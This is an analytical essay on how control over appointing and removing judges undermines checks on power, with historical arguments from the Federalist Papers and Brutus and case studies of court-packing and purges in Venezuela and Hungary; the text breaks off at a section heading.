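# Appointment and removal power as the weak point of separated powers

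## How a check depends on who chooses and removes its members

Separation of powers divides a state's authority among bodies that can restrain one another. Typically, a legislature makes the law, an executive carries it out and courts decide disputes under it. Many countries also have election commissions, audit offices and regulators that are somewhat independent of all three. Any of these bodies acts as a check on another when it can block, reverse or expose what the other does. For instance, a constitutional court that can strike down a statute is a check on the parliament that passed it.

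Appointment power is the power to decide who fills a seat on a court or other checking body, and it includes the power to nominate, confirm, swear in or leave the seat empty. Removal power is the power to end someone's time in office early. When the politicians a court should restrain hold enough of both, the court can keep all its legal powers yet never use them against those politicians. Executives or their parliamentary majorities have gained control of checking bodies this way in Venezuela, Hungary, Poland and the United States. A study of 98 countries over 31 years, published by the University of California institute IGCC, found that attacks on courts were rising, often where other checks on the executive had already weakened. A version of the problem also arises when AI agents create and instruct their own checkers.

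### Madison's rule and his exception for judges

James Madison gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Federalist 51* (1788), during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution. He argued that each department of government needs a will of its own, so its members should have "as little agency as possible" in appointing the members of the others. Applied strictly, this rule would require the people to choose the members of every department, including judges, through unconnected channels. Madison suspected that such a scheme was more workable than it looked, but he accepted departures from it. He reasoned the same way about pay, arguing that if judges depend on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in everything else is "merely nominal".

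Judges were Madison's main exception, for two reasons. The job takes unusual qualifications, so judges should be chosen by whichever method best finds people who have them. Judges also hold their seats permanently, which "must soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever appointed them. Tenure is the legal protection that keeps a member in office, for life or for a fixed term.

Madison's argument relies heavily on his second reason, that permanent tenure soon ends judges' dependence on whoever appointed them. This holds only while nobody can remove them, so it fails wherever an ordinary majority can shorten terms or lower a retirement age. It also assumes that loyalty comes from dependence. A president who picks a judge for her settled opinions does not need her gratitude, and tenure then protects those opinions. Some appointees do disappoint the people who chose them, so Madison was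 not entirely wrong, but careful selection can make this less likely.

In *The Federalist 76* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended a further safeguard, the requirement that the Senate consent to the president's nominees for judgeships and senior offices. He acknowledged that this takes little power from the president. The Senate can reject a nominee, but the president also chooses the next one, so whoever finally gets the post is "in fact his choice". Hamilton saw the Senate's role mostly as a deterrent, because a president who must expose a nominee to "a different and independent body" will be ashamed to put forward a crony.

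Hamilton considered the objection that a president might win over the Senate. He replied that a president might influence some senators but could hardly buy the integrity of the whole chamber, and he pointed to the rule that nobody may sit in Congress while holding another federal office. His reply addresses bribery, but it offers little reassurance where a president and a Senate majority belong to the same disciplined party and want the same judges. It offers even less in a parliamentary system, where the cabinet already commands the majority that votes on appointments.

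The founders left a gap in the rules on removal. In *The Federalist 77* (1788), Hamilton assured readers that a president would need the Senate's consent "to displace as well as to appoint", which would stop a new president from clearing out the last one's officials. Within about fifteen months, both houses of Congress had agreed instead that the president could remove officers alone. Tillman (2010) examines the long dispute over whether Hamilton's sentence was a plain error. Either way, one of the Constitution's chief advocates and the first Congress read the same text in opposite ways on a point that decides whom an official must keep happy.

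The Constitution is firmer about judges, who hold office "during good behaviour", in practice for life unless Congress impeaches and convicts them. In *The Federalist 78* (1788), Hamilton called the judiciary the weakest of the three branches because it commands neither the army nor the budget, and he treated permanence in office as its main defence. He warned that a court could come to depend on another branch "notwithstanding a nominal and apparent separation". Congress may raise a sitting judge's pay but never cut it, a rule Hamilton defended in *The Federalist 79* (1788) on the grounds that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

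Hamilton also opposed letting anyone remove judges for "inability". He argued that nobody knows how to measure mental ability, and that such a vague test would mostly be used against party enemies. New York had avoided the vagueness by retiring its judges at sixty. Hamilton disliked that too, because most people who live past sixty keep their judgement and dismissed judges had no pensions. He did not consider what happens when a government changes the age limit.

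### The levers

A government that wants a friendlier court has fairly few ways to get one. The most complete list is in *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023), which collects cases from around the world, most of them since 1945.

The best-known way to gain a majority on a court is to add seats and fill them with allies, which is packing in the narrow sense. In 1990 President Carlos Menem of Argentina enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine and filled the four new seats, and Argentines came to call the result the "automatic Menemist majority". A purge gains a majority by removing sitting members. Kosař and Šipulová use "court-packing" for both methods, provided the change is irregular and deliberate and alters the balance on an existing court. Sobreira (2026), in *How Courts Die*, distinguishes the two.

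Judges can be removed openly, through impeachment, disciplinary charges or criminal prosecution. The threat alone is often enough. Sobreira describes impeachment in Argentina, from the late 1940s into this century, as a means of pressing justices to resign. Judges can also be removed less openly, through a general rule. In 1977 Bangladesh lowered its judges' retirement age from 65 to 62, and several justices immediately lost their seats. Governments give respectable reasons for such laws, such as making room for younger lawyers, and the laws most affect the highest courts, where the oldest judges sit. A fair test is whether the rule applies to judges already in office. Britain's retirement age of 75, introduced in 1959, applied only to new appointees, so Lord Denning, the last judge with life tenure, stayed until he was 83.

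A government can also lengthen the terms of judges it trusts, for example by raising the age limit, which Sobreira, following earlier scholars, calls court-hoarding. Brazil's Congress raised the limit from 70 to 75 in 2015 to keep President Dilma Rousseff from making more appointments. Without the change, her party would have chosen ten of the eleven justices. Sobreira does not count this as hoarding because the judges who stayed owed Congress no loyalty.

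Where several officials share in an appointment, any one of them can also block it by not doing their part. The Czech president Václav Klaus declined to put forward candidates for the Constitutional Court and severely restricted its work between 2003 and 2005. In Albania, the government blocked the committee that selects constitutional judges in 2017 and 2018. If a judge cannot sit until the head of state has sworn her in, the head of state can block a candidate whom parliament has lawfully elected by refusing to administer the oath.

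Many countries have a council or commission choose judges, partly to limit politicians' influence. Politicians can then try to control the council instead. Hamilton described an early case in *The Federalist 77*. New York's council of appointment, made up of the governor and up to four others, met behind closed doors. The governor needed only two of the four, and Hamilton wrote that two "can too often be managed". The governor could also schedule meetings at times when a stubborn member would find it hard to attend.

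The last way to influence a body is to choose its head. A court president often has some say over which judge hears which case and can keep an unwelcome colleague off the important ones. Kosař and Šipulová document court presidents who sidelined judges for the rest of their terms without dismissing anyone.

These moves leave the court's powers unchanged. Sobreira distinguishes changes to a court's membership from changes to its powers, such as cutting its jurisdiction or its budget. Freedom House's *Foundations of Freedom* makes a similar distinction. Two of the three main tactics it lists, control of appointments and control of discipline and removal, concern who sits as a judge, and only the third limits what judges may review.

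A government has good reason to change a court's members rather than take away its powers, because a court without powers is useless to everyone, including the government. A friendly court with full powers can uphold doubtful laws, approve constitutional changes that could never pass through parliament, and obstruct the next government if the election goes badly. Sobreira adds that even settled autocracies tend to keep their high courts because the courts lend them legitimacy. An observer who reads only the constitution may not see that the court has changed.

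### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose a court has more judges who oppose the government than judges who side with it. Adding a seat and giving it to an ally narrows the gap by one, as does leaving a departing opponent's seat empty. Replacing an opponent with an ally narrows it by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. On a court of 11 with two allies, the gap is seven, so the government needs a shift of at least eight to win a majority.

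| Method | Condition for a majority | Court of 11 with 2 allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add seats and fill them with allies | more than O − L new seats | 8 additions | 10 of 19 |
| Remove opponents and leave their seats empty | more than O − L removals | 8 removals | 2 of 3 |
| Remove opponents and fill their seats with allies | more than (O − L)/2 replacements | 4 replacements | 6 of 11 |

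Appointment power and removal power are therefore much more useful together than separately. The same government could also combine methods, since replacing two judges and adding four seats would give it eight votes out of 15. Leaving seats empty does little to build a majority, but it works well for paralysing a court that needs a minimum number of judges to sit.

By this count a purge takes half as many changes in membership as packing, yet Kosař and Šipulová find that adding seats is the most common strategy. This is probably because adding seats is legally easier. It dilutes the votes of the sitting judges without dismissing any of them, and constitutions tend to protect judges' tenure more strongly than the size of a court. In the United States, Congress can change the size of the Supreme Court by ordinary statute, and the Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that it did so several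 times in the nineteenth century. An act of 1801 would have cut the Court from six seats to five at the next vacancy, but Congress repealed the act before one occurred.

A government can also get what it wants from a court without a majority of the judges. Kosař and Šipulová imagine a government with five friendly judges out of 13 that adds two more, giving it seven of 15. Suppose the court may strike down a law only by a three-fifths vote. The eight other judges had just enough votes to do so on the old court, but the new court requires nine. If the court hears cases in panels, the government needs even fewer allies. When five judges hear each case and a friendly court president picks them, three allies can decide any case the president assigns them.

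All of this assumes that judges vote in blocs, which real judges do only roughly, and that the government can act at will. If it has to wait for ordinary vacancies, their timing matters more than the number of seats. On a court of 15 whose judges serve nine-year terms with evenly spaced starting dates, 15/9, or 1.67, seats fall vacant each year. A party that begins with no allies needs eight seats, which takes 8/1.67, or 4.8, years, longer than the life of a four-year parliament. For a court of N seats with terms of T years, the wait is T(N + 1)/2N, a little over half a term, so judges' terms have to be nearly twice as long as the parliament's to prevent a party from gaining a majority on the court within one parliament.

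Staggered terms only delay a party's control of the court. A party that wins two elections in a row will lawfully gain a majority of the judges, and after nine years in power it will have chosen all of them. A single four-year parliament fills six or seven seats. If the court is split seven to eight, the smaller side can gain a majority through one irregular replacement or two extra seats, so a dispute over a single vacancy around election time can settle who controls the court.

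Hamilton would have objected to the fixed terms. In *The Federalist 78* he wrote that periodical appointments, whoever made them, would be "fatal" to judges' independence, because judges would try to please whoever held the power to appoint. His objection is chiefly to reappointment, so a single nonrenewable term meets most of it, although a judge young enough to work afterward may still be thinking about her next job.

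### A check that answers to nobody

One remedy for influence over seats is to put them beyond anyone's control. *Brutus XV* (Brutus, 1788), published in the *New York Journal* by a pseudonymous opponent of the Constitution, made a strong early case against doing so. It objected that no authority could remove the proposed Supreme Court's judges for error, lower their pay or reverse their rulings. The judges would be independent "of every power under heaven", and Brutus expected that people in that position would soon feel independent of heaven itself.

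Brutus accepted that judges should serve during good behaviour rather than at anyone's pleasure, provided that something else made them responsible. In England, he pointed out, the House of Lords could correct judges' rulings, and Parliament could pass a new law to explain an old one. The English had also won secure tenure for their judges as protection against a hereditary king, a danger that America did not have. The Americans had copied the tenure but not the means of correcting judges' rulings. Impeachment was not enough, in his view, because it covered crimes but not mistakes or incompetence.

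Two months later, Hamilton answered that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and must rely on the executive to carry out their decisions. He was right that a court cannot seize power by itself. He was less convincing on Brutus's narrower complaint that a wrong reading of the constitution would stand for as long as the judges wished, short of an amendment. But Brutus's remedy is worse, because it makes the legislature the judge of its own limits. He would have let the elected legislature interpret the constitution and left voters to punish any abuse.

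In *The Federalist 51*, Madison called a "self appointed authority" independent of society only a "precarious security" for minorities, because such a power may side with an unjust majority or turn on everyone. A court that chose its own members would be hard for a government to capture, but it would be open to the same objection.

The case for removal is stronger for officials who carry out the law. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the view, which it traced back to 1789, that a president keeps executive officers accountable by removing them if necessary. Voters who cannot dismiss a regulator directly can vote out a president who failed to do so. But some of these officers are supposed to restrain the president, and it is hard to let a president dismiss them for incompetence without also letting the president dismiss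 them for doing that job.

Brutus's English comparison suggests a possible solution, because it separates control over a ruling from control over the person who made it. A legislature that overrides a decision has to do so in public, one law at a time, and the judge stays on to hear the next case. Dismissing the judge also affects every later case, including those against the government.

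## Venezuela: a supreme court enlarged and purged, 1999–2026

When Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in 1999, few people defended the courts. A United Nations survey the year before had found that only 0.8% of the population had confidence in them. Lawyers from across the political spectrum told Human Rights Watch that justice had often gone to the highest bidder, and a former attorney general recalled that the top administrative court had once set fees for different kinds of case. Chávez's promise to clean up the judiciary therefore had support even among his opponents.

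Hugo Chávez began with a new constitution. His coalition won over 90% of the seats in the assembly that drafted it, with about 60% of the vote on a turnout below 38% (Bennaim 2020, *The Death of the Autonomous Venezuelan Judiciary*). In August 1999 the assembly declared a judicial emergency, suspended judges' tenure and created a commission that removed hundreds of judges within months. The old Supreme Court accepted the commission, and its chief justice, Cecilia Sosa, resigned. She said the court had "committed suicide in order not to be assassinated" (quoted in Kapiszewski, *The Infrastructure of Justice*).

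Human Rights Watch treats these measures as a popular reform that the government later betrayed. Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) call them an assault on the judiciary disguised as modernisation, and try to isolate their effect by comparing Venezuela with countries that made no radical constitutional change. The corruption was real, but the emergency also established that a pro-government assembly could suspend the tenure of the whole judiciary at once.

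The new constitution protected judges well on paper. It created a Supreme Tribunal of Justice with 20 seats and single 12-year terms. Two-thirds of the National Assembly could remove a justice, but only after the "citizen branch" (the attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller) had found a serious offence. The constituent assembly chose the first 20 justices almost unanimously in March 2000.

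Half of the justices soon turned against Chávez. According to Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice?* (2024), many were loyal to Luis Miquelena, the president's right-hand man, and broke with Chávez when he did, after the attempted coup of April 2002. By early 2004, Venezuelan lawyers generally counted ten justices as allies of the president and ten as opponents. These justices seem to have followed one patron against another, rather than gaining the independence from their appointers that Madison hoped tenure would give judges.

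### Judges without tenure

The constitution also promised lower-court judges secure posts filled by public competition, but Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the Rule of Law* (2004) reports that only 20% of the country's 1,732 judges held permanent appointments. Another 52% were "provisional", waiting for a competition, and 26% were temporary. The problem predated Chávez's presidency, since only 40% of judges had permanent posts in 1997, but the mass dismissals of 1999 made it worse. A programme of competitions produced just over 200 permanent judges before the judiciary suspended it in March 2003. The Tribunal's president said that powerful law firms had tried to control some of the selection panels. A former official who had helped design the programme replied that its double-blind procedure made this virtually impossible.

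Meanwhile, a Judicial Commission of six Tribunal justices, with a pro-Chávez majority, hired and fired judges without tenure. It claimed its discretion to dismiss temporary judges had "no substantive limit whatsoever". On 2 March 2004 it dismissed three Caracas judges who had just released people detained during anti-government protests, citing only unspecified "observations". Appeal courts later upheld all three release orders.

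Judges who did get a hearing were not much safer. The First Administrative Court, the second-highest in the country, heard challenges to government decisions and in 2003 ruled against the government in many of them. It sided with opposition mayors against military interference in their police forces, and it ruled that Cuban doctors working in poor neighbourhoods needed certification from the Venezuelan medical association. Chávez said on his broadcast programme that the people would ignore the ruling on the doctors. In September intelligence officers arrested one judge's driver, and police searched the courthouse. The driver spent 35 days in jail before the Tribunal found that he had committed no crime. In October a disciplinary commission dismissed four of the court's five judges over a legal error in an unrelated 2002 decision; the fifth had already retired.

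Three of the four appealed to the Tribunal. By law it had three days to answer one of their appeals and 90 days to answer another. More than six months later it had answered neither, and its president said this was because the cases were "not a high priority". The government had removed a check on its power without appointing anyone, because their own court no longer had enough judges to sit. By one estimate, 2,000 challenges to the administration were waiting.

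### Two rulings and a law

The Tribunal's conflict with the governing majority in the Assembly began with the coup. In August 2002 a narrow majority of the justices found too little evidence to open a criminal investigation of four generals accused of taking part. The court had first recused two pro-Chávez justices and replaced them with substitutes, which may well have decided the outcome. The day after the ruling, the governing majority set up a commission to investigate the justices. Four months later the Assembly voted to annul the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling, saying he had given false information about his qualifications. Arrieche won a temporary injunction from his own court and kept his seat.

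The other dispute concerned a referendum on removing Chávez from office. In March 2004 the National Electoral Council rejected 876,017 of the petition's 2,708,510 signatures, which left it short of the number required. The electoral chamber, one of the Tribunal's six, restored the signatures; opposition justices held two of its three seats. A week later the constitutional chamber decided that it could review the electoral chamber's ruling and overturned it, so the opposition had to collect signatures again. The constitutional chamber reliably voted three to two for the government in major cases, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Crafting a Chavista Court* (2009), so one justice changing sides would have reversed the result.

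In May 2004 the Assembly passed a new law on the Tribunal, and Chávez signed it a day later. The law raised the number of justices from 20 to 32 by adding two to each chamber, which gave the government control of the chambers as well as the full court. In the electoral chamber, two new allies would turn a one-to-two minority into a three-to-two majority.

The governing coalition had only a slim majority in the Assembly, so the law also reduced the number of votes needed to appoint a justice. A candidate who failed to get two-thirds of the Assembly in three ballots could now win a seat on the fourth by simple majority. All 20 sitting justices had received two-thirds support, although Venezuelan lawyers disagreed about whether the constitution required it.

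On removal the constitution was clear, and the law went around it in two ways:

- **Annulment.** The Assembly could annul a justice's appointment by simple majority if the justice had given false information when applying, had a "public attitude" that damaged the Tribunal's prestige, or undermined the functioning of the judiciary.
- **Suspension.** If the citizen branch unanimously sought a justice's removal for a serious offence, the justice was off the bench until the Assembly voted. The Assembly's president was supposed to call that vote within ten days, but nobody could enforce the deadline. A coalition without two-thirds could therefore keep a justice out indefinitely by never holding the vote.

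The constitution also required a two-thirds vote to change laws of this kind. The coalition passed this one by simple majority.

The Assembly used the law within weeks, annulling Arrieche's appointment in June for the same alleged false statements as in 2002. This time the constitutional chamber rejected his appeal, and a few months later it revoked the coup ruling he had written. After the citizen branch accused two justices behind the referendum ruling, Alberto Martini and Rafael Hernández, of a serious offence, they retired rather than face indefinite suspension.

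In December the Assembly filled the 12 new seats and five vacancies, and added 32 substitutes, making 49 appointments in one day. "This time we will not score own goals," said Pedro Carreño, a pro-government legislator. Human Rights Watch reported at the time that the coalition had kept the names from opposition members until the vote.

If the court had really been split ten to ten, the 12 additions alone would have given the government 22 of 32 seats. Filling the vacancies as well gave it between 25 and 27, depending on which side the two other departing justices had been on. The government did not need the removals to win a majority, but they got rid of the justices behind the two rulings that had angered it most, and the remaining opponents could see that they might lose their seats for such a ruling.

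### The coalition's defence

Some supporters of the law argued that the justices had too much work, as Franklin Roosevelt had argued in 1937 when he tried to enlarge the US Supreme Court. Human Rights Watch asked four sitting justices and a former one about this, and they agreed that only two of the six chambers had difficulty keeping up. The Tribunal's president, who was considered a Chávez ally, could say only that extra justices in the other chambers would help with administration. The electoral chamber had the fewest cases but still got two more justices.

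The more serious defence was that opposition justices had stopped applying the law, and the coup ruling was the main example. Officials also complained that lower courts had not acted against illegal conduct during the general strike of 2002–2003, which cost the country billions of dollars in oil revenue. Their complaint about the coup ruling had merit. Human Rights Watch itself called the ruling "highly questionable", and the 2009 *Caracas Chronicles* article, which criticises the 2004 law, describes a bloc of justices so committed to the opposition that they declared that the events of April 2002 were not a coup.

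Human Rights Watch accepted that parts of the opposition had subverted the rule of law and that some judges might have let politics affect their decisions. It argued that the government should have responded by reducing political influence over judges, and that this law increased it instead. Officials promised to use their new powers with restraint, but Human Rights Watch answered that the rule of law cannot depend on the self-restraint of those in power.

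This reply is right about the remedy, but it overlooks a real difficulty. Removing a justice took a two-thirds vote, and the Assembly was so evenly divided that the coalition had no constitutional way to remove even one who had behaved badly if the opposition protected him. Such a rule shields partisan judges along with independent ones. Still, a complaint about one biased ruling could at most justify stricter recusal rules or a way to reopen the case, and could hardly justify letting one side name 17 justices. Members of the coalition also undercut the defence. The legislator Iris Varela said that the law would get "the 10 coup-backing justices" off the court, and those 10 were all of the coalition's opponents on it.

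### The new majority at work

One of the law's main sponsors in the Assembly, Luis Velázquez Alvaray, received one of the new seats. His new colleagues then made him president of the Judicial Commission, where he oversaw the removal of about 400 lower-court judges. Most judges still lacked tenure, so the commission could dismiss them summarily. It also made hundreds of permanent appointments, and by the end of 2007 the share of judges with tenure had risen from 20% to 54%. A captured court had chosen these judges, so a reform that would otherwise have been widely welcomed now protected that court's appointees.

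Soon after Chávez signed the law that remade the Tribunal, several jurists challenged it, mainly over the new ways of removing justices. The Tribunal had to rule on the challenges itself. It took three years to respond, then dismissed the petitions on procedural grounds, saying the petitioners had lost interest. It refused to recuse three justices who held the new seats, including Velázquez Alvaray, although a ruling against the law would have cost them their jobs.

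In 2014 the Venezuelan lawyers Antonio Canova, Luis Herrera, Rosa Rodríguez and Giuseppe Graterol published *El TSJ al servicio de la revolución* ("The Supreme Tribunal at the service of the revolution"), which tried to measure how compliant the court had become. According to Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014), they examined 45,474 decisions made from 2004 to 2013 by the constitutional, electoral and political-administrative chambers, the three that most often deal with the state, and found none against the government. A summary by the group Un Estado de Derecho dates the sample from 2005 to 2013.

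Critics of the government often overstate the figure by describing it as 45,474 cases without a defeat. Of the 20,798 decisions from the constitutional chamber, 40% came from constitutional complaints against other courts' judgments, 31% were procedural orders and 17% were requests to review rulings, according to Un Estado de Derecho's breakdown. The government need not have been a party to most of these, and the remaining 12% comes to about 2,500 decisions. Human Rights Watch also mentions a 2005 ruling that the attorney general could not sue the newspaper *El Universal* over an editorial, so the count of zero depends on which chambers and decisions the lawyers included. Even so, if the court heard a few thousand real disputes with the state over nine years and never ruled against it, that record would be hard to explain by the merits of the cases.

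### A captured court against an elected legislature

The 17 justices appointed in December 2004 had terms running to December 2016. In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, just enough for a two-thirds majority, and would have chosen their successors. But 13 justices had taken early retirement that autumn, and on 23 December, days before the new legislature took office, the outgoing one filled their seats and named 21 substitutes. The balance on the court did not change, but the new justices could expect to sit until 2027.

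On 30 December, before the new Assembly had met, the Tribunal's electoral chamber suspended the election of four deputies from the state of Amazonas. Three of them were from the opposition, which was left short of 112 seats. Caracas Chronicles (2015) described the government's strategy that week as using the court to overturn part of the election result. When the Assembly swore in the three opposition deputies anyway, the Tribunal held it in contempt and declared its acts void.

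In 2016 the Tribunal upheld an economic emergency decree that the Assembly had rejected, and struck down an amnesty for jailed opponents of the government. It also ruled that the Assembly could not revoke the December appointments. In 2004 the constitutional chamber had let a pro-government Assembly annul Arrieche's appointment by simple majority.

At the end of March 2017, the constitutional chamber announced that while the Assembly remained in contempt, it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself or delegate them to a body of its choice. The attorney general, who had until then been loyal to Chávez's successor, President Nicolás Maduro, called this a break in the constitutional order. The chamber withdrew part of the ruling within days. The Organization of American States declared the decisions "an alteration of the constitutional order", and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights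 called them a "de facto nullification of the popular vote" (International Commission of Jurists, 2017).

The retreat changed little. Later in 2017 the Tribunal ruled that Maduro could call a constituent assembly on his own authority, whereas Chávez had first put the question to voters in 1999. The opposition set up a rival supreme court in exile, and Bennaim notes that two judiciaries then claimed authority under the same constitution. According to the annual report *El camino a la dictadura*, the Tribunal helped prosecute two opposition deputies in 2018, and one of them, Juan Requesens, was jailed.

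Maduro could leave the elected Assembly in place and cite a series of court judgments that its acts had no legal effect. If he had closed it by decree, he would have had to admit what he was doing.

### Twenty seats, then 32 again

The governing party regained the Assembly in the 2020 election, which most of the opposition boycotted. In January 2022 the new Assembly cut the Tribunal from 32 seats back to 20, which is hard to reconcile with the 2004 argument that 20 justices were too few for the workload. In April it filled all 20 seats, reappointing several sitting justices even though the constitution limits them to a single term. In August 2024 the Tribunal certified Maduro's disputed re-election, although the electoral council had not published the detailed results.

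In January 2026 United States forces captured Maduro, and the constitutional chamber ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. The Tribunal already had four vacancies, and eight more justices then reportedly asked to retire. By August substitutes had taken 12 seats. Runrun.es reported in *Incorporaciones de magistrados suplentes en TSJ viola orden establecido en la ley* (2026) that eight of the 12 were sitting in chambers for which the Assembly had not chosen them. Two of those eight were presiding over their chambers. The law requires substitutes to be called in the order of their appointment, but the Tribunal's presidency had ignored that order.

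In May the Assembly had raised the number of seats back to 32. Supporters said this would speed up the court's work, as their predecessors had said in 2004, and make it more plural. In August, in talks promoted by the United States, the government and the opposition agreed to replace every justice and restart the selection (El Universal, *Venezuela acuerda renovar a todos los magistrados del Tribunal Supremo*, 2026). Human Rights Watch had once proposed a milder measure, a single two-thirds confirmation vote on each justice appointed since the 2004 law.

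The agreement also led to a reform, passed on 1 September, that enlarged the committee that screens candidates from 21 members to 23, with 11 legislators and 12 representatives of civil society, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Venezuela Moves Closer to Reshaping Supreme Court*. Civil society has a majority of one, but the Assembly chose those 12 representatives from 127 candidates (CiudadCCS, *AN aprueba a 12 miembros restantes del Comité de Postulaciones del TSJ*). The Assembly is overwhelmingly pro-government (El Día, *Asamblea aprueba reforma de justicia*, 2026).

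In early December the committee was interviewing 1,343 applicants (Padilla, 2026, *Comité avanza en entrevistas a aspirantes al TSJ*). It expected to send a shortlist to the citizen branch around 17 December (La Verdad, 2026, *Comité prevé entregar lista de preseleccionados al TSJ*). The Assembly will then make the final choice. Because the opposition has little voting power there, its influence over the new court depends mostly on whether the government keeps to the agreement.

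## Hungary: a constitutional court filled by one party and partly emptied by the next, 2010–2026

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally, the Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP), won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to amend or replace the constitution. Venezuela's governing coalition had lacked the votes its constitution required, so it passed a law that went around the constitution. Fidesz and KDNP both amended and replaced Hungary's constitution within two years, so most of what they did to the Constitutional Court was legal in form.

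The court had been the main check on Hungarian governments because the parliament has only one chamber. Scheppele (2012), in *How to Evade the Constitution*, ranks it among the world's most powerful courts in the 1990s and says that successive governments always tried to follow its decisions.

### How Fidesz reached eight seats of 15

Before 2010 the parties in parliament nominated constitutional judges on an equal footing, so a government needed some opposition support to put a candidate forward. Fidesz changed this rule soon after the election and could then nominate and elect judges alone. It first filled two vacant seats, electing Mihály Bihari and István Stumpf, a minister in Orbán's first government.

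In September 2011 parliament enlarged the court from 11 seats to 15. Another judge, László Trócsányi, had left to become an ambassador, so Fidesz had five more seats to fill. Filling them brought the number of judges it had chosen to seven, one short of a majority, when it would have chosen only three if the court had kept its 11 seats.

New judges also received terms of 12 years instead of nine, and parliament took over from the judges the power to choose the court's president. Fidesz also cut the court's powers in two ways while judges it had not chosen still held the majority. The court could no longer fully review budget and tax laws while public debt was above 50% of GDP, a restriction that came out of a dispute over a retroactive 98% tax. And citizens, who had been able to challenge any law whether or not it affected them, could now challenge only a law or judgment that did. Scheppele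 thought this second change made it much harder to bring disputes about the separation of powers before the court.

*Statement of human rights NGOs on abolishing the upper age limit* (2013), by the Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Helsinki Committee and Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, records each appointment and so shows when Fidesz's appointees became a majority. Constitutional judges had to leave at 70. Bihari reached that age in February 2013, and Fidesz replaced him with László Salamon, one of its former members of parliament. This did not change the balance, because Fidesz had also appointed Bihari. In April, András Holló, a longer-serving member, reached the limit too. His successor, Imre Juhász, was the eighth Fidesz appointee on the 15-member court, which gave the party's appointees a majority.

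### Twenty-three rulings

The same three groups then tried to measure the new majority's effect by checking whether rulings in 23 high-profile cases went for or against the government's interests. Ten of the cases were from before Fidesz's appointees became a majority and 13 were from after. According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's summary, the government lost all ten of the earlier cases and won ten of the 13 later ones.

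Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the ten victories had been distributed at random over the 23 cases, all ten would have fallen among the later cases about once in 4,000 tries. The choice of cases is a bigger worry, because the groups that chose them and judged what the government wanted had opposed the appointments from the start.

In March 2013, weeks before Juhász's election, parliament passed a large constitutional amendment that wrote into the constitution many provisions the court had objected to. After that, even a fully independent court would have had to rule for the government more often. This is another reason the two totals are not enough to separate the effect of the new judges from that of the new text.

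The votes of individual judges are better evidence, because all the judges in a case apply the same constitution. The study found that three of Fidesz's appointees, Egon Dienes-Oehm, Béla Pokol and Mária Szívós, had almost always sided with the government even while it was losing. The results changed because these judges gained colleagues who voted with them, not because their own views changed.

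### Retirement at 62

Since Hungary's first judiciary act, in 1869, judges on the ordinary courts had been able to serve until 70. A law that took effect on 1 January 2012 made them retire at the general pension age, then 62. The Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 33/2012. (VII. 17.) AB* (2012) reproduces government figures showing that 274 judges were affected. Of these, 228 had to retire by the end of June and 46 by the end of the year.

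The law removed nearly a tenth of the country's judges. Scheppele reports that it removed a quarter of the judges on the supreme court, now called the Kúria, and almost half of the presidents of the appeal and county courts. A new National Judicial Office, led by a close friend of the Orbán family, chose the replacements with almost no constraints.

The government defended the change as pension policy, saying that judges would retire at the same age as other public employees and that younger lawyers would find more openings. But the general pension age was about to rise by three years, to 65, and parliament had phased in that increase by year of birth so that nobody lost out suddenly. It cut the judges' retirement age by eight years almost at once. Slovakia was the only other EU country where judges had to retire as early as 62.

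Several of the judges complained to the Constitutional Court, which ruled for them on 16 July 2012 and annulled the rule back to the day it took effect. The court held that such a sudden change violated judges' independence, and that parliament had no good reason for giving judges different retirement ages based on when they were born. The court split seven to seven, with Bihari not taking part, and under its rules the president's side won a tie. Parliament had by then taken over the choice of future presidents, so it would also choose who broke future ties.

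The judges divided largely according to who had appointed them. All six of Fidesz's other appointees dissented, along with one longer-serving member, Barnabás Lenkovics. The other seven longer-serving members voted to annul the law, including some conservatives whom observers had expected to side with Fidesz.

The dissenters disagreed about why the complaint should fail:

- **Independence covers cases, not jobs.** István Balsai and Dienes-Oehm argued that nobody may take a judge off a particular case, but that parliament may end judges' careers by a general law. Scheppele called this shocking. A judge who expects to lose her job once a case is over is hardly free while she is hearing it.
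- **The rule was part of the constitution.** Szívós, Lenkovics and Péter Szalay pointed out that parliament had also put the new retirement age into a set of transitional provisions to the constitution, which they said the court could not review. Scheppele granted that they had a point, but replied that the constitution itself required only a "general" retirement age, and the one in the law varied from judge to judge.
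- **The case came too early or too late.** Pokol thought that the judges should have gone to the labour courts first. Stumpf thought that the case was moot because they had already lost their posts. On Stumpf's view, a government could avoid review by dismissing people quickly enough.

### A victory without reinstatement

The court annulled the rule but none of the individual dismissals. By then 228 judges had gone, and a week before the decision became public, the head of state, János Áder, had signed the orders dismissing the other 46. Orbán responded to the ruling by saying that "the system remains".

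Tünde Handó, who led the National Judicial Office, told the dismissed judges to try the labour courts. The Constitutional Court had just explained that this was no real remedy while the rule stood, because a labour court could check only a judge's age and whether officials had followed the procedure. Handó also promised the newly appointed judges that they would keep their posts whatever the labour courts decided. Scheppele blames the Constitutional Court too, because it received the complaints in January and February and could have suspended the law, but did not rule until July.

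The European Commission also sued, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in November 2012. The court treated the case as age discrimination at work rather than as an attack on the courts. It accepted that a common retirement age and a better balance of ages were legitimate aims, but found that they did not justify cutting the judges' retirement age so abruptly. In 2013 parliament adopted a retirement age of 65, phased in over ten years, and let the dismissed judges choose between reinstatement and compensation. Only about a quarter returned to their old posts. Those who had led a court could regain that position only if it was still vacant, and Handó's office had filled many of these positions.

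The government therefore lost in two courts but still replaced most of the judges it had removed. A general rule can work faster than litigation because it removes hundreds of people on a single date, while each of them has to seek reinstatement separately. Poland's government later tried a similar law on its own Supreme Court.

### One president removed early, five judges kept late

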